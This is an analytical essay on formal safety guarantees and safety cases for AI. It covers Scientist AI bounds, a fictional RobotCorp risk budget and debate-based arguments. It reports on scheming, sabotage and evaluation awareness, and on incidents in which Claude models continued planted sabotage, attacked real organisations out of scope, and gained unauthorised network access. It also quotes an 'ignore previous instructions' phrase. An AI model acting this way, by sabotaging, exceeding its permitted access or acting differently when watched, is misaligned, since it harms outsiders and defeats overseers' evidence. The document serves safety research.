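The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ concerns harms that require the predictor to be wrong many times. To keep a harmful plan going, the predictor would have to underestimate the risk at decision after decision and give other answers consistent with those underestimates. It keeps no memory between questions, so this coordination would have to come from its fixed parameters, and most ways of being wrong are unrelated to any particular plan.

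The paper's example is a predictor that acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. $H$ is severe harm to a number of users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot can cause this only gradually, through many replies that each make a user a little more vulnerable, and the guardrail would have to approve nearly all of them. Take 100 users with 100 critical replies each, and suppose that 1% of the predictors in a loss band would wrongly approve any given reply. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that approved all 10,000 would be

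$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, however those errors are related.

Given that warning, the number is much less convincing. A network uses the same parameters to answer every question, so its errors tend to have common causes. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 fails to classify agreeing with a user's despair as harmful. That single mistake might lead it to approve all 10,000 replies, in which case $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least one in 1,000. The same difficulty arises in the Alignment Research Center's example, where one cause might switch on 20 features together.

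A mistake of this kind involves no deception. The definition of a dangerous predictor doesn't mention intent, so it covers both a predictor with a hidden goal and one with a blind spot, provided that they add the same risk. The developer therefore doesn't have to work out what the network intended, but $R_{\text{shell}}$ has to be small for blind spots as well as for schemes. The argument that deception is hard to coordinate applies only to schemes. The best answer in the paper for blind spots is that a mistaken belief about despair would conflict with much else in the data, such as clinical studies and other phrasings of the same question, and that the conflict would raise the loss. This is plausible for a well-studied danger but less so for one that nobody has written about.

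The loss may also penalize dangerous predictors only weakly. The paper requires training to give a non-negligible share of its weight to safety questions, but that share could be spread over a great many questions. Suppose training uses log loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, and gives 1% of its weight to a billion safety questions. If the predictor estimates a 1% risk on 10,000 of those questions where the honest figure is 30%, its average loss rises by only about 0.00000008. The argument therefore has to rely more on such predictors being rare than on the loss penalizing them.

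### Counting the ways to be wrong

An appendix to the paper replaces the independence calculation with a geometric one. Imagine the honest posterior at the centre of a sphere, with all the predictors of a given loss on its surface. Each direction from the centre is a different way of being wrong. There are $d$ independent directions, and $m$ of them matter for the harm. A point chosen at random on the sphere has, on average, a share $b = m/d$ of its squared error in the directions that matter. A dangerous predictor needs a larger share, $v$. The probability that a random point has at least that share is no more than

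$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{2}\left[v\ln\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]\right).$$

The table applies this to three invented cases in which a predictor is dangerous if 2% of its squared error is in the harmful directions.

| Ways to be wrong ($d$) | Ways that matter for the harm ($m$) | Upper limit on the dangerous share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $10^{-850}$ |
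| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | $10^{-1{,}900{,}000}$ |

The first two rows have the same proportions, but the first limit is nearly useless and the second is extremely small. The limit depends most on how many independent ways the network can be wrong.

The paper takes this to be roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, which is astronomically large. That seems too high, because a network with ten billion parameters can change in at most ten billion independent directions, however many questions people might ask it. The number of directions that matter in practice could be far smaller. The paper also acknowledges that real networks are not spread evenly over a sphere. If unusually many networks lie in the directions of the harmful errors, the limit could be much weaker.

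The appendix then multiplies the limit by $e^K$ to account for the effect of training. $K$ measures how well the things an optimiser can detect, such as the slope and curvature of the loss, would identify a dangerous predictor among others with the same loss. According to the appendix, $K$ is probably of about the same order as $m$. In the second row of the table, a $K$ of 2,000 would be only a fifth of $m$, but $e^{2{,}000}$ is about $10^{869}$, which would cancel the whole limit. In the third row, the same $K$ would make no practical difference. Further factors account for an uneven starting distribution and the number of different patterns that could lead to the harm.

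This makes part of the argument testable. Researchers could plant a harmless stand-in for danger in small networks, compare networks with the same loss, and see whether the slope or curvature predicts which ones have the stand-in. If it does, $K$ is large and training could be selecting for the stand-in without anyone intending it.

### What tests could show

Nobody can calculate $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ for a real system, as the paper acknowledges, but it proposes a way to prove an estimate wrong. Researchers would train many predictors from separate random starts, note which loss bands they end up in, and have red teams look for dangerous ones there. If the red teams found many in a narrow band, that would be evidence against a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. The error might instead be in the estimate of $C_{\text{bad}}$, since these predictors have been through training,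 but the bound would fail either way.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. By the rule of three, developers would need three million training runs without a dangerous predictor to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. They could do some of these runs with small models, but the result would apply only to models of that size and to that training method.

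Even that figure assumes the red team judges every predictor correctly. A predictor is dangerous if the honest posterior gives $H$ too high a probability, but nobody can calculate the honest posterior. A red team can be fairly sure of its verdict when it finds a predictor approving obviously harmful actions, but not when it finds nothing wrong, because the predictor may err on questions the team didn't ask. The paper concludes that tests can refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small but cannot certify it without a structural argument.

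A stricter threshold doesn't avoid the problem. A lower $A_{\text{safe}}$ means a predictor outside the dangerous set carries less risk, but it also puts more predictors into the set, so $R_{\text{shell}}$ may rise. The developer would then have a weaker guarantee of a safer outcome. The theorem doesn't help the developer choose a threshold.

### Harms outside the argument

The argument is about harms that require many errors. If a single answer could give a terrorist the missing step for a weapon, one wrong risk estimate would be enough to cause the harm. The theorem would still be true in that case, but if 1% of accurate predictors made the error, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be about 1% and the bound would not be reassuring.

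The paper also leaves out several other dangers:

- People might misuse the system deliberately, for instance by removing the guardrail.
- Attackers might search for questions on which the risk estimates are wrong. The design should resist some familiar tricks, because it records "ignore previous instructions" as something that somebody wrote, but this is a hope for future work.
- Someone might choose the prior or the training data so that even honest answers lead to harm.
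- Several predictors might interact, or a developer might build an agent on top of one.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, acknowledges most of these limits. It describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. But its claim that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" goes further than the theorem. A predictor could become more accurate on average while keeping a rare and dangerous error, and a cautious guardrail withholds accurate answers that people could have used.

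Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, writes that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that the world wants agents. Bengio now believes that developers can turn the predictor into an agent and keep the same kind of guarantee by asking it which actions would achieve a goal safely. He thinks this works only if the same developer trains both the agent that proposes actions and the guardrail that checks them, because a separately trained agent could learn to find the guardrail's mistakes. This is a significant limitation for LawZero's first planned product, a guardrail for other companies' agents.

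### Objections and replies

One objection is that the network might contain a hidden planner that gives honest-looking answers while pursuing a goal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that such a planner must either reason through the Explainer in plain language, where people can read it, or produce a coordinated pattern of wrong risk estimates, which the theorem covers. They accept that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the network may hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. Their reply is sound, but its answer to the second kind of planner depends on the same two unknown quantities.

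*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the bound for single actions is circular, and this objection may also apply here. The theorem's premise is that training does not make dangerous predictors much more common among those of equal loss, and its conclusion is that training seldom produces dangerous predictors. The conclusion does not simply restate the premise, because it also requires dangerous predictors to be rare at the start. But the two are close enough that a sceptic about the conclusion will probably reject the premise too. The theorem is still useful because it shows researchers which two quantities to study.

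The description of Scientist AI that preceded *Safety from Honesty* drew broader criticism. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that honest answers could still be unsafe. For example, if asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that involves building a dangerous AI agent. The guardrail is supposed to withhold such an answer, but it can do so only if the predictor predicts the harm.

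The same critic doubts that a system can learn what causes what if it never acts, because correlations alone fit many causal explanations. Bengio replies that the predictor can learn from records of what any person or machine has done, which would include other people's experiments. Where those records fit several explanations, an honest predictor would remain uncertain. The guardrail would then withhold more answers, so the main loss would be in usefulness. Finally, the critic argues that a system trained on human text also learns human characters, including malicious ones. The intended solution is to label the text as communication acts, which needs testing on a large model.

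How soon that can happen depends partly on money. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. LawZero plans to train small models (fewer than ten billion parameters) from scratch and to fine-tune large existing ones. Fine-tuning is far cheaper, but Bengio accepts that it loses the guarantee, because the theorem assumes that training starts from random networks, among which dangerous predictors are supposed to be rare. If a developer starts from a single existing model that is already dangerous, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is 1. Bengio thinks that fine-tuning may still make models measurably more honest, and that good results could persuade companies to pay for training from scratch.

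Until then, a developer would be unwise to rely on the predictor alone. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection and proposes adding other, partly independent controls. Independence is valuable because the same flaw in the predictor can produce a harmful answer and hide the risk of releasing it.

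## Using definitions and bounds in a safety case

A developer with several partly independent controls still has to decide whether together they are enough. Nuclear and aerospace engineers make such decisions with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with one claim about the whole system and breaks that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases, or similar documents, for future models that cross certain capability thresholds. The definitions and probabilities in such a case have to support a decision to deploy.

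### RobotCorp's risk budget

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The top claim is that three months of using the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm.

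Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of every product that contains the agent's code. This definition sets a violation threshold on harm instead of behaviour. An accident in which a robot crushed one worker's hand would probably fall below it. The 1 in 10,000 limit is also a choice, and Barrett and colleagues list its lack of a derivation as an open weakness. If 1,000 companies each ran an agent at this limit, together they would cause an unacceptable harm about once every two and a half years.

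The case then shares out the 1 in 10,000 as a *risk budget*, in which each source of harm gets its own limit.

| Source of harm | Limit for three months' use | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 in 10,000 | Top claim |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate case on misuse |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Split into mistakes and scheming |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to another separate case |
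| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Split by route to harm |
| Scheming, through product code | 1 in 40,000 | Worked out in detail |
| Scheming, through RobotCorp's own systems | No figure | Outlined |

Scheming here means covertly and intentionally pursuing an aim that conflicts with RobotCorp's.

The limits can be added because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

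$$P(A \text{ or } B) \le P(A) + P(B).$$

This holds whether or not the events are independent. Barrett and colleagues justify the addition by assigning each harm scenario to exactly one branch, based on its dominant cause if it has several. But it is enough for every scenario to be in at least one branch. Counting a scenario twice makes the total too high, which is safe, but leaving one out makes it too low.

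The rule can leave some accidents out of the safety case. Suppose the agent disguises a harmful change and a tired engineer approves it without reading it. The people writing the scheming case might attribute the accident to the engineer's mistake, while those writing the case on mistakes might attribute it to scheming. Both cases could then be sound without either covering the accident. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the rule on mixed causes.

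The last split is unfinished because the draft sets no separate limits for the two routes. The product-code branch already uses the full 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming, which leaves nothing for harm through RobotCorp's own systems. The draft requires only that this second risk be "acceptable". If it also received 1 in 40,000, all the limits together would add up to 1 in 8,000, and the top claim would no longer follow.

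### Evidence for 1 in 40,000

By the rule of three, sampling alone would need about 120,000 clean, representative trials to support one of the 1-in-40,000 claims with 95% confidence. Each trial covers three months of use and then the working life of the products. The three-month periods alone add up to 30,000 years. Treating each code change as a separate trial doesn't help, because the limit per change is much lower. If the agent submits 10,000 changes in three months, the limit averages 1 in 400 million per change, which would take 1.2 billion clean trials to show.

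Dividing the budget makes sampling harder, since 30,000 clean trials would be enough for the top claim. It is worthwhile only if engineers can then use other kinds of evidence for each part. For product code, the draft relies on three claims: the agent lacks the ability to scheme, reviewers and automated tools catch harmful code before it joins the product, and physical limits on the robot prevent injury if they miss it.

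An invented calculation shows what layers can do. Assume the worst about the agent, that it will make one serious attempt at sabotage in the three months. If code review misses at most 1 attempt in 200, and the physical limits fail against at most 1 in 200 of the attempts that get through, the chance of harm is at most

$$\frac{1}{200} \times \frac{1}{200} = \frac{1}{40{,}000}.$$

Testers could support each of these figures with 600 planted attacks and no failures, so a total of 1,200 trials would replace 120,000. Both bounds would hold simultaneously with at least 90% confidence.

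The saving depends on assumptions about the attacks. The second 1 in 200 must hold for code that has already fooled the reviewers, and an agent good enough to fool them may also know which commands the physical limits allow. If the agent makes 100 attempts instead of one, the bound rises to 1 in 400. The planted attacks must also be as good as the agent's own. To meet this condition, Barrett and colleagues require an adversary that codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read the whole codebase and the review process, and can spread one attack over any number of changes.

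They also require that the checks have no failure modes in common, and rate the lack of support for this as a serious open problem. For example, if the agent helped write the tools that check its code, the tools could all miss the same flaws.

A further condition limits the claim to one configuration, meaning a model version, its supporting software and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not merge it until RobotCorp has tested the new configuration. This prevents a bound for one model from being applied to its successor. Suspending the agent does not affect code already in customers' robots, so the draft adds audits and recalls.

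No one has yet gathered the evidence for the new controls. The argument that the agent cannot scheme comes from a Google DeepMind case about the company's own offices, under its own oversight, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. Barrett and colleagues expect to drop this argument. They also no longer use the case to support deployment, only to help the head of product development decide whether to pay for more work on the controls. That is a sensible use of an unfinished case because a decision to stop the work can be reversed, unlike an injury.

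### Which hazards belong on the list

A risk budget bounds only the harms someone thought to include. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this criticism of safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). They come from safety engineering and argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following the process that produces one.

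One complaint is that these safety cases select hazards inconsistently, often by the size of the harm. An influential 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues calls harm catastrophic if it involves billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Training a model towards the wrong goal is a well-known hazard at any scale. Feakins and colleagues ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, or only if the model is also superintelligent and scheming, and who decides this. A model that flatters its users could cause psychological harm and still be left out of such a case.

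They also object that most of these cases begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing bad enough to block its release, and concludes that it is safe. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout the design that reduced the chance of harm. Tests such as firing birds into engines are one step among many.

Safety engineers would follow a different order when choosing hazards. They first describe the system and where people will use it, then list potential sources of harm and the events that could turn each into harm. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. They remove the hazard if they can. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, record what they did in a *hazard log*, and give a named person responsibility for accepting or further reducing the *residual risk*. They continue this process until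 the system is retired.

In Britain, the usual standard for residual risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The owner of the risk keeps reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Meeting a fixed risk limit does not replace this test. If a $500 cut-off switch would halve the danger from a robot, RobotCorp should fit it even if the risk is already below 1 in 10,000.

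This procedure gives developers a better way to build a list, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. Feakins and colleagues' worked example covers two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they took both from the literature they criticise. They also expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI, so their criticism applies more to which branches a risk budget includes than to the figures assigned to them.

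Barrett and colleagues compared a draft of RobotCorp's safety case with British government guidance on human insiders, such as employees who sabotage their employer. They found three routes to harm that the draft had missed: the agent could manipulate employees, make a malicious employee more skilled, or help an outsider get into the company's systems. All three combine a person's actions with the agent's, so they fall on the boundary between "human malice" and "no human malice", where the rule for sorting scenarios is least clear.

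### Honest in all but a fraction ε of cases

Another approach is to accept that a model will make some errors and arrange its work so that a few errors can't do much damage. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faking experimental results. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so lies and mistakes both count as errors and nobody has to establish intent.

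The agent learns through debate, because people cannot judge much of its work directly. In the proposed version, one model, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. A second model, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The debate then moves to one of these claims, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough for a human, or a model imitating one, to judge. The judge's decision determines the reward. If the debate works as intended, neither model can gain by being dishonest when both play as well as they can.

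The safety case needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the models close to their best possible play.
2. Models that play this well give wrong answers in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly larger fraction, $\varepsilon$.
4. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first three claims would give a bound on the share of wrong answers, and the fourth connects that bound to harm. Buhl and colleagues cannot yet establish the first claim, because a model might avoid trying certain arguments so that training never rewards them. Ruling this out could require a method for eliciting bad contexts, which nobody has. The second claim fails if a model can win with an *obfuscated argument*, one whose flaw neither model can find with its available computing power. It also fails if human judges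 repeatedly make the same mistake.

The fourth claim depends on where the agent works. The agent runs for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends out a research paper, and the developer then resets the datacentre. A separately trained checker debates the paper several times, and people use the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and argue that successful sabotage would still take a minimum number of bad actions, $Z$.

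For example, suppose a run has 1,000 actions, $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 1,000 and sabotage needs 10 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is one. If bad actions are independent, the chance of 10 or more in a run is about one in nine million.

Independence is a generous assumption for an agent that might be scheming. An average error rate of 1 in 1,000 is compatible with nine perfect runs followed by one that contains 10 errors. Without independence, all that follows from the average is

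$$P(\text{at least } Z \text{ errors}) \le \frac{n\varepsilon}{Z} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 0.001}{10} = \frac{1}{10},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster, as well as a small $\varepsilon$. Continued training helps with errors that debate exposes, but a scheming agent would choose the ones it does not expose. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder to spread a plan over several runs, though copies of the same model might still act alike without communicating.

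Buhl and colleagues call a setting *low-stakes* if $\rho k$ is small compared with the total value at stake, where $\rho$ is the most value that one decision can destroy and $k$ is the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. If a bad decision costs at most $1,000 and the developer retrains the model after every 100 decisions, bad decisions can cost at most $100,000 before the developer can correct the model.

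When one error is a catastrophe, $Z$ is 1. In the example, the chance of at least one error in a run is 63% if errors are independent. Limiting the average error rate alone would keep that chance below 1 in 40,000 only if $\varepsilon$ were at most 1 in 40 million. The third claim also fails, because retraining after a catastrophe comes too late, and a model that behaved well in training could wait for an opportunity to do something irreversible. RobotCorp's robots are a high-stakes setting in this sense, because one merged change could kill someone unless the physical limits prevent it.

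Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the argument. The agent could debate several candidate actions before taking any of them, which would lower the error rate further. People may also judge wrongly less often when the stakes are obvious, so the mistakes that remain may be mostly harmless. They present both as hopes for future research, and they consider even the low-stakes argument weak with current techniques.

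### Whether a test resembles use

Both the 120,000 trials and the planted attacks that test each layer have to be representative. Recent results for Anthropic's Claude models show several ways test conditions can distort a measured rate.

A test's starting point can change its result. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research in any of the models it tested. But when it started models partway through sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. A safety case that used only the unprompted test would report a sabotage rate of zero for all of them.

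The 7% estimates how often the model carries on with sabotage that is already under way. To turn it into a rate for ordinary use, a developer has to know how often the model is in that position during real work. If this happens in one session in 1,000, and the model behaves as it did in the test, the rate is 7 in 100,000 sessions. The probability of harm is lower still, because people may catch the sabotage before it does damage.

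A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. It may recognise the test without writing this down, so Anthropic looks for signs of awareness with tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

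Awareness on this scale does not make a test worthless, but it limits what the test can prove. Let $a$ be the rate of dangerous behaviour when awareness of the test shapes the model's choices and $u$ the rate when it doesn't. The measured rate is

$$m = 0.43\,a + 0.57\,u.$$

Since $a$ cannot be negative, $u$ is at most $m/0.57$, or about 1.8 times the measured rate. If 120,000 trials are clean but awareness shaped the model's choices in 43% of them, only the other 68,400 surely count. These support a bound of about 1 in 23,000 instead of 1 in 40,000. Restoring the 1 in 40,000 bound would take about 210,000 trials in total.

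Even the factor of 1.8 assumes that the other 57% of cases resemble real use and that the tools detect all the awareness that matters. A more cautious developer might exclude every trial in which the model even suspected a test. If it suspected one in 95% of the 120,000 trials, only 6,000 would count, the factor would be 20, and the bound would be 1 in 2,000. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that awareness has on the model's behaviour.

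Researchers can measure how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour by changing that awareness. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing it made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour less common. This suggests that ordinary tests underestimate how often such behaviour occurs.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also raise the measured rate. In July 2026, UK AISI gave the earlier Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, with real internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took out-of-scope actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi,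 Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise.

A model that attacks people only because it thinks they are simulated might not do so in ordinary use, so the 9 in 43 could overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model wrote about simulations. This is the right default for a safety case that needs an upper bound, because a developer who excludes attacks that the model attributed to a simulation is relying on the model's own explanation.

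### What goes into the numerator and denominator

Counting real incidents avoids some of these problems, but the rate depends on what the developer divides by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

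Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of one per 47,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, in which models also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the four incidents amount to one per 120 million transcripts. This rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because models had no comparable opportunity in most of the added transcripts. A safety case for an agent with internet access should use the rate among transcripts in which the model could have reached the internet.

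An incomplete search undercounts dangerous behaviour. UK AISI used an automated monitor to find models cheating in its tests, and it presents its results as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. A safety case needs an upper bound, so the developer also has to bound the share of cases that the monitor misses.

Late detection has the same effect. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August. A developer who calculated a rate at the end of a three-month window like RobotCorp's would have missed it.

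The four incidents also don't give a rate for released products, because the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic's released models have. Test conditions also change. UK AISI allowed internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests when Mythos 5 attacked real people, but according to Anthropic it no longer does. The change protects outsiders but makes the tests less like the work people give the model, so a result with no incidents is harder to apply to real use.

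In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which explains the change, resembles a safety case in form, with numbered claims and sub-claims, and lists evaluation awareness among its limitations. Its main claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These phrases avoid more precision than the evidence could support, but nobody can add them up and compare the total with a limit of 1 in 10,000.
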